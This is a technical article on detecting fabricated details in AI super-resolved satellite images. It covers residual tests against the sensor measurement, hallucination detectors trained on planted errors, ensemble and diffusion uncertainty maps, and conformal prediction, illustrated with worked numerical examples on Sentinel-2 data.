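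That conclusion is sound for the alternative the researchers tested, that the houses were absent. It doesn't rule out every other object that might leave the same trace, such as greenhouses of similar brightness. To check for those, an analyst would have to paste them in too. The test also requires a known, linear forward model, in which the traces of separate details add up. The researchers knew the model exactly because they had calculated the low-resolution images themselves. With a real Sentinel-2 image, an analyst would know the blur and noise only approximately. Someone also has to judge by eye whether the altered image is realistic.

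### Realism and uncertainty

Buyers often judge sharpened images by how real they look. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves that a certain kind of realism increases error. Suppose that, given the measurement, the true reflectance of a cell follows a bell-shaped distribution with variance σ². A model that always outputs the mean has an error variance of σ². A model that outputs a random draw from the distribution is more realistic, because its values vary as real ones do, but they vary independently of the truth, so its error variance is 2σ².

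The general theorem replaces variance with entropy power, a measure of how widely the errors scatter for a given measurement. The inherent uncertainty is the entropy power of the possible true scenes, and no model's errors can have a lower entropy power than that. A model is perfectly realistic if, for each measurement, its outputs have the same distribution as the true scenes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the errors of a perfectly realistic model have an entropy power at least twice the inherent uncertainty. They also find that small gains in realism increase the errors' entropy power more when the images have more pixels.

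They tested the idea by enlarging everyday photographs fourfold with many different methods, and by filling in missing parts of other images. No method combined high realism with low uncertainty. However, entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the main experiments used an upper bound on it instead. None of them used satellite data.

The theorem doesn't prove that a sharper satellite image is more likely to contain a false road. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the errors, which stays the same if the same amount is added to every error. A network that always produced the same image from a given measurement, with the same false road in it, would therefore have the lowest possible uncertainty. It would also score badly for realism, even if the image looked perfect to a human viewer, because its outputs would have no spread. The theorem concerns averages over many scenes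 and whole images, so it can't be used to identify a false detail in any one of them. It is still a good reason not to choose a product on looks alone.

### What learned patterns can add

One could object that the shed example ignores everything a network learns in training, such as that roads usually continue across a gap, roofs tend to be rectangular, and sheds are much more common in gardens than in ploughed fields. These patterns, which researchers call the prior, are real information about the world, and it is legitimate to use them to choose among feasible scenes.

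The prior can make a reconstruction completely accurate if only one realistic scene fits the data. Iagaru and colleagues showed this by blurring and shrinking images of handwritten digits, then training networks to restore them. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had the same small version. A network trained without noise fabricated nothing in the first 100 test images and restored even the digits missing from its training. They then raised the noise level to 0.6, which was larger than the distance of 0.2 to 0.4 between the closest small images. A network trained at that level turned a 4 into a 9, which was consistent with the small image. Both networks were trained without the same digits, but this led to fabrication only when there was too much noise to tell the digits apart from the data.

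A prior also helps on average when the new images resemble the training images. Bhadra and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 scans of adult brains and tested it on simulated scans that recorded a third of the full data. They compared it with two methods that use no training images, one that favours smooth areas with sharp edges and one that fits an untrained network to each scan. The table gives the median similarity to the true image (1 is a perfect match) in the regions with the largest null-space errors.

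| Test images | Trained network | Smoothness method | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult brains, like those in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Brains of children in a study of epilepsy surgery | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The trained network lost nearly all its advantage on the children's scans, and in one example it added false structures that the other two methods did not. These scans also came from different machines, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline was due to anatomy. Satellite work often involves a similar mix of changes, since light and haze can differ in a new region along with the ground cover.

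Diffusion models that restore images alternate between two steps: using a prior to make the image more realistic, and correcting the image to match the measurement. The first step can introduce a false detail, and the second does little to remove it if the detail barely changes the measurement. Jin and colleagues made the first step more cautious and left the second unchanged. When people compared restored faces, each with a large missing square filled in, they preferred the new version 91.9% of the time, excluding ties. A better prior can therefore reduce fabrication, at least on familiar subjects such as faces.

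Rare objects are harder. Suppose 1,000 rural pixels all read 0.19, 20 of them contain a shed, and nothing else in the images helps to tell them apart. A network trained to be right as often as possible would draw bare soil every time. It would be right for 980 pixels and omit all 20 sheds. In a suburb where 900 of 1,000 such pixels contain a shed, the same strategy would draw a shed every time and fabricate 100. The network would be highly accurate in both places, but only because of how common or rare sheds are there, not because of anything in the individual pixel. An analyst who already knew that most gardens in the suburb have sheds would learn nothing from seeing one in the output.

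This matters most when the analyst is looking for an exception, because the usual appearance of the area is then a poor guide. People often order a satellite image because something may have changed, such as a new building, a crater or a temporary camp. Iagaru and colleagues give a medical example. They took a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac in the brain, removed the part that would have changed the measurement, and pasted the rest into a scan. The altered scan looked realistic, but the network's reconstruction showed no cyst. The network would have erased a real cyst of this kind too, and produced a convincing image of a healthy brain.

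The library method has the same weakness. If the library contains no sheds, the pixel that reads 0.19 will match only different soils, and the estimated diameter will be small even if a shed is there. Adding sheds to the library would correct the estimate, and adding them to the training set would make the network more likely to draw one. Neither would show whether this pixel contains a shed. That requires another measurement of the place.

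## Comparing the output with the original measurement

An analyst can catch some fabricated features without ordering another image, because those features, if real, would have changed what the sensor recorded. The analyst calculates what the sensor would have measured if the output were true and compares that with what it did measure. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* makes this comparison the first step in checking any doubtful detail and treats an output that fails as inaccurate.

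### The residual test

1. Find the file that went into the network, at the same processing level, and convert its numbers to reflectance.
2. Line up the output with that file.
3. Run the output through the forward model, which blurs it and averages it down to the sensor's pixels, separately for each band.
4. Subtract the real measurement. The difference is the residual.
5. Divide each residual by the noise.
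6. Flag single pixels, and groups of touching pixels, where the result is large.

Each pixel gets a score z = (f(x̂) − y) / σ, where x̂ is the output, f the forward model, y the measurement and σ the noise.

The first step, converting stored values to reflectance, is easy to get wrong. Since January 2022, the values stored in Sentinel-2 files have included an extra 1,000, which leaves room for slightly negative values over very dark surfaces. OPT-MPC's *Data Quality Report* (2024), from the group that monitors the satellites' performance for the European Space Agency, gives the conversion as subtracting the 1,000 and then dividing by a scale factor, normally 10,000. A stored value of 2,600 is therefore a reflectance of 0.16. Without the subtraction, the result would be 0.26, and the whole scene would fail the test.

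Take the 10 m pixel of sixteen cells again, this time in a field where the sensor measured a reflectance of 0.16. The network draws a shed roof at 0.40 over two cells and leaves the other fourteen at 0.16. The forward model predicts 0.19, as in the earlier example, so the residual is 0.03, which is six times the noise if the noise is 0.005. Noise alone would produce a residual that large in about two pixels out of a billion, so the pixel as drawn is almost certainly wrong.

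To confirm that the roof is the cause, the analyst can replace its pixels in the output with those of the surrounding soil and run the test again. In this example, the residual drops to zero. If it had stayed large, the cause would lie elsewhere. A positive residual means that the output is too bright, which also happens when a network leaves out something dark, such as a pond.

The test suits super-resolution best. Where thick cloud hid the ground in the original image, any ground the AI filled in would pass. For a radar image translated into colour, the forward model would have to predict radar echoes from colour alone.

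### Choosing the noise level and the threshold

The 0.005 in the example is mostly an allowance for errors in the forward model, because the sensor's own noise is small. According to *Sentinel 2 Products Data Quality*, a set of slides on the satellites' measured performance, the signal in the red band is about 230 times the noise at a standard brightness. For a pixel at 0.16, that means noise of roughly 0.001. The squares of independent errors add, so sensor noise of 0.001 and a model error of 0.0049 together make 0.005.

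A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fabricated features through. If the threshold is three times the noise, anything that changes the pixel by less than 0.015 passes, including the same shed with a duller roof, at 0.27.

ACRI-ST (2025), a company that works on Sentinel-2 quality control, described software that can help estimate σ by calculating each pixel's uncertainty. The calculation includes instrument noise and stray light. It omits the error left over from deconvolution (the correction of blur) and any error from the network or the analyst's forward model, so the result is a minimum for σ.

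Alhammoud and Rodat (2025), in *Summary of Level-1 Radiometry Validation session*, report that Sentinel-2's absolute calibration is good to within 3%, which is about 0.005 for this pixel. If the network worked from the same file the analyst is measuring, this error is in both the output and the measurement and largely cancels. It doesn't cancel if the analyst uses a scene from another satellite. Alhammoud and Rodat also warn that differences in the exact wavelengths each sensor records can change a measurement by up to about 10%, or 0.016 here, which would exceed three times the noise even if nothing were fabricated.

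The threshold also depends on how many pixels the analyst searches. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 27 pixels in every 10,000 will exceed three times the noise by chance. At 10 m resolution, a square kilometre has 10,000 pixels, so the number of false flags is tolerable. A full Sentinel-2 tile has about 120 million pixels and would produce over 300,000 false flags.

Requiring two adjacent pixels to exceed the threshold in the same direction reduces the expected number in the square kilometre from 27 pixels to about 0.07 pairs. But it would also discard the shed, which affects only one pixel. A sensible compromise is to flag single pixels above five times the noise and connected groups above three times the noise.

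Long, faint features need a different calculation because no single pixel stands out. Suppose a fabricated track raises each of nine pixels in a row by twice the noise. Together they add up to 18 times the noise of one pixel, while the noise in the sum is only √9 = 3 times that of one pixel, so the track as a whole scores 6, against 2 for each pixel. This assumes that the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, but resampling an image onto a map grid makes neighbours share some of it. Measuring how residuals vary over a plain area, such as a lake, gives a more realistic figure.

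### When the blur or alignment is wrong

A real building can fail this check if the forward model has the wrong blur. Suppose a metal roof fills one pixel and is 0.30 brighter than the surrounding soil, which has a brightness of 0.16. The optics keep 80% of that extra light in the pixel and spread the rest equally over its four neighbours, so the sensor measures 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. If the analyst's model keeps 90%, it predicts 0.43. The residual of 0.03 is again six times the noise, even though the roof in the network's output is correct.

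The model predicts slightly too little light in each neighbouring pixel, with residuals of −1.5 times the noise, so the roof appears in the residuals as a bright centre with a dark ring. If every bright object in the scene has the same ring, the model's blur is wrong. Too much blur in the model also causes misses. If the model wrongly moved 60% of the fabricated shed's light into other pixels, the residual at the shed would fall from 0.03 to 0.012, which is below three times the noise.

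Poor alignment leaves lines along edges, positive on one side of a field and negative on the other. OPT-MPC found that about 95% of repeat Sentinel-2 images line up to within 5 m. That is good for mapping, but 5 m is half a pixel, and a product that merges several dates has the same error. At the boundary between soil at 0.16 and woodland at 0.04, a half-pixel shift can change a pixel by 0.06, or twelve times the noise.

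OPT-MPC publishes measurements of each satellite's blur, which are a better starting point than the standard image-shrinking routine that Iagaru and colleagues used. The analyst can then adjust the blur and shift to minimize the residuals, but should fit one blur and one shift to the whole scene. Adjusting them separately around each building might hide a fabricated roof by treating it as a local focus error.

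### Fabrications that pass the test

Now let the network darken the soil around the shed. The sensor still measured 0.16 and the noise is still 0.005.

| What the network draws | Two roof cells | Fourteen soil cells | Predicted pixel | Residual ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof on unchanged soil | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 6 |
| Roof on slightly darker soil | 0.40 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 3 |
| Roof on darker soil | 0.40 | 0.126 | 0.16 | 0 |

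The shed in the last row is still false, but comparing the output with the measurement doesn't reveal it, for the reasons given in the previous section. A network can produce such a shed without being specially designed to. When a diffusion model corrects its image to match the measurement, it can keep the roof and darken the soil to compensate.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) call fabrications intrinsic if they break agreement with the measurement and extrinsic if they preserve it. The shed in the top row is intrinsic and the one in the bottom row is extrinsic. Their formula for extrinsic errors also requires that inverting the forward model give different results for the output and the truth. Taken literally, this is impossible because the forward model predicts the same measurement for both, but they clearly mean that the images differ while the measurements match.

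The definition compares predictions without noise, which an analyst can't do. A shed that changes the pixel by 0.01 is intrinsic by the formula, but it passes the test when the noise is 0.005 and the threshold is three times the noise. A less noisy sensor or a more accurate forward model would expose it. The same shed could be extrinsic in one band and intrinsic in another, so the test should use every band the network received. A roof that is brighter than the surrounding crops in red but darker in near infrared can only pass if the network darkens the crops in red and brightens them in near infrared, which may give them an odd colour that a viewer would notice.

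Extrinsic errors also occur in practice. Iagaru and colleagues gave simulated Sentinel-2 measurements of altered scenes to a diffusion model, which restored details from the original scenes that were absent from the altered ones. All the outputs they examined agreed with the measurement.

### Planting errors to train a detector

A network trained on known fabrications might catch some that the residual test misses. Examples are hard to collect because people disagree about what counts as a fabrication. Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark fabricated patches in 50 images, and the experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree on 70% of patches by chance, a kappa of 0.30 means they agreed on 79%.

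*HalluGen* avoids this problem by planting the errors, so their locations are known. It uses a diffusion model that, after each step, adjusts the image to fit the measurement. It picks one to three patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide, in detailed parts of the image. For an intrinsic error, it reverses the adjustment inside the patch, pushing the image away from the measurement. For an extrinsic error, it keeps the adjustment but also pushes the patch away from the true image, in pixel values and in the features that a pretrained network computes from them. It stops pushing for the last ten steps, which lets the diffusion model smooth the edges. A final check rejects patches that don't fit the definition of the intended error type.

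The main dataset has 1,450 images of each kind and 1,450 ordinary reconstructions. The planted errors look convincing. Two experts who tried to tell them from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time. The table gives the mean squared errors inside the patches.

| Patch | Disagreement with the measurement | Error against the true image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 0.006 | 0.022 |
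| Intrinsic error | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic error | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic patches were almost twice as far from the truth as the ordinary ones but fitted the measurement better, so anyone who chose between them by residuals would have picked the fabricated ones.

Kim and colleagues then trained a detector that receives the measurement and the output but not the true image. It blurs both slightly, extracts features from each and uses the combined features to decide whether the output contains a fabrication. They report its performance as AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a fabrication than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUC was 0.91 on intrinsic errors and 0.77 on extrinsic ones. On 300 hand-labelled real outputs from three restoration networks, it was 0.73.

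The drop to 0.73 may partly reflect the labels, given the disagreement among experts described earlier. The 0.77 is more surprising, since extrinsic errors leave no mismatch between output and measurement to detect. The detector has probably learned what brains usually look like, or some trace of how *HalluGen* plants errors. If it relies on what is usual, a similar detector for satellite images might flag a real but unusual building as fabricated.

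These figures come from brain scans. According to the supplement to *HalluGen*, the dataset covers only healthy adult brains and the measurements are simulated. Kim and colleagues also planted errors in pictures of industrial parts and everyday objects, but not in satellite images. Before relying on the figures for satellite work, researchers would need to plant roads, sheds and vehicles in satellite scenes, using the blur, noise and bands of a real sensor, and then show that a detector trained on those scenes also finds errors that sharpening networks make on their own. The labels should come from sharper images taken at nearly the same time, because expert opinion is too unreliable. The test should also include regions and networks absent from training, and real but rare objects that the detector should not flag.

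The method could have trouble with narrow features and smooth areas. The detector's initial blurring could remove a 3 m track, which is only one or two pixels wide in an image sharpened to 2.5 m and much narrower than the planted patches. *HalluGen* also has difficulty planting errors in smooth areas, because the diffusion model tends to erase them. These areas include ploughed fields and open water, where a false shed or boat could matter a great deal. *Quantifying the Domain Gap in Cross-Sensor Diffusion Super-Resolution* (2026) assembled a useful set of matched Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope images to measure how models trained on artificially degraded images perform on real ones.

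### Agreement by construction

A developer can also make any output agree with the measurement after the network has finished. *InfScene-SR* does this with aerial images of the California coast, shrunk from 0.6 m pixels to 3 m and then sharpened. The correction, called a projection, shrinks the output, subtracts it from the measurement, enlarges the difference and adds the result to the output.

For the false shed, the predicted pixel was 0.19 and the measurement was 0.16, so a simple projection subtracts 0.03 from all sixteen cells. This lowers the roof to 0.37 and the soil to 0.13. The average is now 0.16 and the residual is zero, but the image still contains the false shed.

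The table gives the paper's results for a scene of 21 million pixels. Agreement is in decibels, where an increase of 10 means the mean squared error is ten times smaller. The last column gives the overlap scores mentioned earlier, which compare maps of iceplant, an invasive plant, with a map drawn by experts. The map made from the real 0.6 m image scored 0.758.

| Image | Agreement with the 3 m input | Agreement with the real 0.6 m image | Overlap of plant maps |
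|---|---|---|---|
| Input enlarged without a network | 42.0 | 28.8 | 0.725 |
| Network output | 20.4 | 19.5 | 0.755 |
| Network output after projection | 45.1 | 27.1 | 0.744 |

The enlarged input agrees well because it adds no detail, and the projected image agrees because the projection forces it to. The projection also fixed an error, a smooth colour shift that had made red 33 grey levels too dark. Before that correction, the residual test would have flagged much of the scene, and the analyst would have learned little from it about any particular building. Afterwards, nearly everything would pass, and the plant map was slightly worse.

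*InfScene-SR* therefore uses two further checks. Its error map, made with the real 0.6 m image, showed no sign of an inserted object. In the plant map made from its output, 87.3% of the area marked as iceplant was correct, compared with 79.7% in the map made from the enlarged input. The paper argues that invented vegetation would have lowered this figure. That is good evidence against false iceplant, but it doesn't cover sheds or tracks. The map also included less of the real iceplant than the one made from the enlarged input (84.9% against 88.9%). Both checks require a sharp image or an expert map of the same place, and an analyst trying to verify a shed usually has neither.

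Some satellite products are designed to force the output to agree with the original. ESA's SEN2SR software sharpens Sentinel-2 images to 2.5 m. Its final layer takes the broad patterns of brightness from the original and only the fine detail from the network. ESA says that the output, when degraded again, precisely matches the input. This helps guard against intrinsic fabrications and keeps the colours accurate for tasks such as crop monitoring. But Jin and colleagues point out that residuals don't directly measure whether visible details match the true scene, and ESA's benchmark scores fabricated details separately from consistency. If an analyst runs the residual test on a SEN2SR image with the same degradation that the software uses, the residuals will be close to zero whether or not the sheds in the image exist.

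## Reading the model's own uncertainty

If comparing the output with the measurement leaves a feature in doubt, an analyst can look at how much the model's output might have varied. Some products include an uncertainty map, which estimates how far off the output may be at each pixel, but most don't. Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, reviewed 87 machine-learning datasets on Google Earth Engine, an online platform for satellite data, and found uncertainty estimates for only 17. Even a layer labelled "confidence" may not help much. Sialelli and colleagues give the example of WorldCereal, a global crop map whose confidence layer is the rescaled probability of the winning class. The map's makers warn that this "does not reflect actual accuracy".

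### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty arises when several scenes fit the same measurement, and no amount of training removes it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model saw too few similar places in training, so more training images would reduce it. Most methods estimate only one of the two. According to Sialelli and colleagues, they also tend to leave out errors from before the model runs, such as a failed cloud mask or poor alignment.

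Even a perfect estimate of data noise can easily be misread. Of the 1,000 rural pixels that all read 0.19, 20 contain a shed with a roof at 0.40. A model that had learned these frequencies exactly would predict 0.19 for an average 2.5 m cell, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. A roof at 0.40 is nearly nineteen standard deviations above that prediction. Anyone who assumed that the possible values followed a bell curve would rule out a shed, although one pixel in fifty contains one. The standard deviation is correct, but on its own it can't show that there is a small chance of a large difference.

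### How each estimate is made

The cheapest estimate is a predicted variance. The network gets a second output, v, next to its predicted value û, and training minimises

(u − û)² / 2v + ½ log v

where u is the true value. A larger v shrinks the first term but increases the second, and the average is lowest when v equals the average squared error. If the errors are typically 0.02, the best v is 0.0004. This takes only one run of one network. However, the network learns v from its errors on the training images, so v gives no warning of a kind of place that was missing from them.

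Valsesia and Magli (2021), in *Permutation invariance and uncertainty in multitemporal image super-resolution*, used a variant of this formula to combine nine 300 m images from the European Proba-V satellite into one 100 m image. In one scene, the predicted uncertainty was higher around a river bed that had changed between dates. Training the model to predict uncertainty also improved the near-infrared images slightly, from 48.41 to 48.72 decibels.

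Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step. It normally stops after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout the operator leaves it running, processes the same image perhaps 20 times and measures how much the outputs differ. This needs no extra training, but Sialelli and colleagues say that it systematically underestimates uncertainty because the thinned-out networks are all closely related.

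An ensemble consists of several networks, each trained from a different random start. If five of them give a cell reflectances of 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21, the mean is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.014. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. Each network can also predict the variance of its own output. One global map of tree height used ten such networks, each run over the whole world. The average of the ten predicted variances estimated data noise, the variance of the ten predictions estimated model uncertainty, and the total variance was the sum of the two.

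A diffusion model needs no second network, because it starts from random noise and different noise gives a different image. Running it many times on one measurement shows the range of scenes it can produce from that measurement.

| Estimate | Source of the spread | Mainly reflects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | An extra output | Data noise | One run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off at random | Model ignorance | Many runs of one network |
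| Ensemble | Different random starts in training | Model ignorance | Many trainings and many runs |
| Repeated sampling | Different starting noise | Ambiguity in the data, as the model has learned it | Many runs of one diffusion model |

### The uncertainty map of LDSR-S2

LDSR-S2 is a diffusion model that sharpens Sentinel-2's blue, green, red and near-infrared bands from 10 m to 2.5 m. Donike, Aybar and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Super-Resolution of Multispectral Sentinel-2 Imagery With Latent Diffusion*, describe how it makes an image and an uncertainty map:

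1. It enlarges the 10 m image to the size of the output and compresses it with an encoder, a network trained to summarise images. A patch of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128.
2. It places a grid of random noise beside the compressed image and removes the noise in about 100 steps, using the compressed image as a guide.
3. A decoder turns the result into a 2.5 m image.
4. It repeats the process with new noise and calculates the standard deviation, σ, of each pixel across the samples.

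The map gives each pixel a range of ασ on either side of the predicted value, with α set to 1 by default. If the values followed a bell curve and the samples varied as much as the possible true scenes do, this range would contain the true value about 68% of the time. Donike and colleagues assume the bell curve and do not report how often the range contains the true value. Compression reduces the computing needed for each sample, but the map still takes 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single image.

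Donike and colleagues say that the ranges correlate strongly with hallucinations, but they support this with only a handful of example images and don't quantify the correlation. The main examples use 10 m images that software made from sharper American aerial photographs, so the true scene was available for comparison. Uncertainty was high along a road and field boundaries, and in a forest where the model had produced realistic but incorrect texture. In a real Sentinel-2 scene, a bridge and a building had higher uncertainty than the surrounding water, but there was no sharp image to check them against. They call for further validation of the map.

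An uncertainty map that is bright along most edges is of limited use to an analyst who doubts one particular road. The road can appear as a bright line if all the samples contain it but differ on its position, or if only a third of them contain it. The samples would be more informative, because the analyst could count how many include the road. A producer who has already generated 20 samples would need little beyond extra storage to supply them.

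Another example contains a faint diagonal line across a field. The line almost disappeared in the 10 m version, and the model did not recreate it in any of its samples. When every sample shows plain field, the spread among them does not indicate that something is missing.

The map can miss rare features in the same way even if the sampling is perfect. If each sample of the rural pixel has a 2% chance of containing a shed, there is a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance that 20 samples contain none and the map shows no sign of a possible shed.

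### Learning uncertainty without sharp images

Training a network to predict the variance of its output normally requires sharp images for comparison, which many satellites don't have. Zheng, Dewil and Arias (2026), in *Self-Supervised Uncertainty Estimation For Super-Resolution of Satellite Images*, avoid this requirement for SkySat, which takes bursts of overlapping frames. During training, they withhold one frame, and the network combines the others into an image with pixels half as wide, along with a variance for each pixel. They then keep every second pixel of this image to predict the withheld frame, and compare the prediction with the frame itself. A random shift of up to one pixel in each direction ensures that every output pixel is checked at some point.

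The withheld frame is noisy, so the formula replaces v with v plus the variance of the sensor noise. Without that correction, the network would count sensor noise as uncertainty about the scene. Zheng and colleagues prove that, if the noise estimate is right, the best possible network gives the correct mean and variance for each pixel, even when the values don't follow a bell curve.

They tested the method on simulated bursts, for which they had the sharp originals, and compared it with ordinary training on those originals. The new method's images were almost as accurate (54.05 versus 54.24 decibels), and its variances fitted the actual squared errors equally well. Its ranges were slightly too narrow. Their actual coverage differed from the stated coverage by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the pixel's position in the grid, compared with 2 to 3 points for ordinary training.

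The variances appear to carry real information. After training, the withheld frame goes back into the input, so a quarter of the output pixels have a direct measurement that the others lack. The network gave those pixels an average 90% range of 0.0042, compared with 0.0055 to 0.0058 for the rest, although nobody had trained it to make that distinction. However, the method estimates data noise, so its variances would not reveal that a landscape was unfamiliar to the network. Zheng and colleagues have also yet to report results on real bursts.

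### Testing whether a map is informative

A sparsification curve tests an uncertainty map against known errors. The tester sorts the pixels by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones a few at a time and recalculates the average error of the rest. If the map is informative, the error falls.

Suppose eight of ten pixels have an error of 0.01 and two have an error of 0.05, for an average of 0.018. The tester removes two pixels.

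| Order of removal | Average error of the remaining eight |
|---|---|
| Random, on average | 0.018 |
| By a map that ranks one of the two bad pixels among its top two | 0.015 |
| By the true errors | 0.010 |

The last row shows the best result any map could achieve. Valsesia and Magli plotted all three curves for Proba-V and found that their map did better than random removal. Iagaru and Gottschling (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensemble Methods for Super-Resolution*, did a similar test at a single point on the curve. They used ensembles of networks to sharpen Sentinel-2's 20 m bands to 10 m, and tested on artificially coarsened images because no true 10 m version of those bands exists. Removing the most uncertain 5% of pixels reduced the error in a band by up to 15%. Ensembles of 10 to 15 networks were more accurate than smaller ones.

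They also removed the 5% of pixels with the largest null-space part (the part of the output that the measurement does not determine), which reduced the error by up to 7%. Pixels with a large null-space part looked much like those on which the networks disagreed, so the disagreement seems to follow real gaps in the data at least some of the time.

A good curve shows only that the ranking is useful. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would make the stated ranges ten times wider but leave the curve unchanged. To check the size of the uncertainties, the tester can divide each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the predictions are right, the results have a standard deviation of 1. A value of 2 means that the typical error is twice as large as predicted. Sialelli and colleagues recommend reporting this separately for each region or type of land cover, because an average can hide a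 region with poor results. A few false buildings would barely affect either test, because they occupy so few pixels.

### When agreement misleads

Sialelli and colleagues warn that the members of an ensemble learn similar biases in the same regions and agree where all of them are wrong. For example, suppose five networks were trained on the same images, in which every pale line across a field was a farm track. If an analyst gives them a field with a newly buried pipeline, all five may draw a track with clear edges in the same place, and the uncertainty map will show low uncertainty there. Their agreement shows only that their different random starts made little difference.

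Low variance between copies of a model establishes little about whether the detail they add is real. In *Self-Supervised Super-Resolution for Sentinel-5P Hyperspectral Images*, Ali, Crosnier and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a network on the same data to make the satellite's pixels four times finer. Sentinel-5P monitors gases in the atmosphere, with pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 km, and no sharper version of its images exists to check the results against. In band 7, a short-wave infrared band, the copies typically differed by about 3% of the average brightness, which Ali and colleagues describe as stable.

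In a separate test, they shrank the original images first so that they had a true answer to compare with. The same kind of network scored 23.86 decibels in band 7, while simply interpolating between pixels scored 24.48. The network's mean squared error was therefore roughly 15% higher, even though its output agreed far better with the measurement. The network did better than interpolation on a measure of structural similarity, and the two tests involve different scales, so this result doesn't prove that the five copies were wrong together. But their agreement and their consistency with the measurement don't rule it out.

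The same paper describes a C-shaped pattern of five blobs that was clear in one band and barely visible in another. Sharpening the second band with a network trained only on that band made the pattern more visible. This is better evidence than agreement among copies, because the two bands are separate measurements. Ali and colleagues still caution that agreement between bands cannot establish that a structure is real, since a feature may be strong in one band and absent in another.

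Low variance can even be a bad sign. If a product matches the measurement but its uncertainty map shows low variance where the sensor data can't determine what is there, the earlier theorem on consistent models implies that the product fabricates details in at least one feasible scene.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to turn any model's output into a range with a stated average coverage. Suppose an analyst wants ranges that miss the truth no more than 10% of the time:

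1. Collect 99 pixels whose true values are known and that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on them and sort the 99 errors by size, ignoring the sign.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest error. Say it is 0.02.
4. For each new pixel, report the predicted value plus or minus 0.02. A prediction of 0.16 becomes a range of 0.14 to 0.18.

This works because, if the new pixel comes from the same mix of places as the 99 calibration pixels, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error only if it ranks between 91 and 100, which has a 10% chance. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be good, although a poor model produces a wide range.

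Singh and colleagues used a more flexible version to map tree height across Africa. Their model predicted a lower and an upper limit for each place, and the calibration step adjusted both, so the ranges could be wider where prediction was harder. The target coverage was 95%, and they measured 95.15% in countries they had not used for training or calibration. The average range was 9.28 m wide, which may be too wide to tell scrub from young forest.

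The guarantee is an average over all the places tested, so a model can meet it while being wrong about every instance of a rare feature. Suppose 300 of 10,000 image patches contain small buildings. A model that is wrong on all 300 and right everywhere else has 97% coverage overall, which exceeds a 90% target, but 0% coverage on the patches with small buildings.

Spatial correlation weakens the guarantee in another way. Neighbouring pixels share soil, haze and model bias, so their errors tend to be similar. If the 99 calibration pixels are independent, the coverage from one calibration set typically lands within about 3 percentage points of 90%. If they instead come from nine fields, and all eleven pixels in each field have the same error, the analyst has only nine independent errors, and the typical deviation grows to about 9 points. Coverage would still average 90% over many calibration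 sets, but the analyst has only one.

A new region or season breaks the assumption that new pixels resemble those used for calibration. Suppose the analyst calibrates in summer and gets a range of 0.02, with 60% of summer errors below 0.01. If low sun and bare soil double every error in winter, the same range covers only 60% of winter pixels. Singh and colleagues say that changes in the atmosphere, land use or climate would require recalibration. The problem could arise even if the model hadn't changed, and nothing in the product would reveal it.

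### Confidence masks for sharpened images

A range of reflectance values is hard to use when deciding whether a building is real. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, instead produce a mask that marks which parts of a sharpened image to trust. They start with any uncertainty map, such as the variance of repeated samples, and trust the pixels whose uncertainty is below a threshold t.

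To choose t, they take n calibration images with known sharp versions and find the worst mismatch inside the trusted area of each one. They then pick the largest t for which

(sum of the worst mismatches + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where 3 is the largest mismatch possible on their scale and α is the error level the user will accept. With 99 images and α = 0.1, the worst mismatches can add up to at most 7. The guarantee is that the worst mismatch in the trusted area of a new image will be at most α on average. It holds however poor the uncertainty map is, but a poor map leaves less of the image trusted.

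A mismatch can be defined by a difference in colour or by a person's judgement. In one version, people mark the parts of each calibration image that differ from the truth, and each marked pixel counts as 1. The worst mismatch is then 1 if the trusted area contains any marked error. With α = 0.187, the setting in one of the paper's examples, fewer than 19 images in 100 should have a marked error anywhere in the trusted area. This measure suits false buildings better than average coverage does, because a single marked error counts against the whole image. It would also count a missing building if the people marking the image noticed it.

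However, the mask rejected large areas of the example images. Adame and colleagues found that less of each image was rejected when they blurred the images before comparing them. This may not be worthwhile for satellite images, since blurring might hide a narrow false track. In their tests the error stayed just below the guaranteed level, but the images were ordinary photographs of subjects such as landscapes, buildings and food.

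They also calculated how the limit changes if some calibration images come from the wrong source, for example because the model saw them in training. If only m of the n images are valid, the limit rises from α to α(n + 1)/(m + 1). With 20 invalid images out of 99, a limit of 0.1 becomes 0.125. The formula holds for images from any other source, so it also covers a new region. If 19 of the 99 calibration images come from that region, the limit is 0.5. If none do, the limit is 10, which is higher than the largest possible mismatch, so there is no guarantee.

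### Repairs and their price

One fix for the 300 buildings is to calibrate only on patches that contain buildings, so that "building" remains a possible answer in 90% of them. How many of the other 9,700 patches also keep that answer depends on how well the model's score separates the two kinds of patch. If the score is no higher where a building exists, keeping the answer open in 270 of the 300 means also keeping it open in about 8,730 of the others. The guarantee still holds, but the analyst learns almost nothing about which patches contain buildings. A better score would leave the answer open in fewer patches, but someone would still have to find and label enough small buildings to calibrate on.

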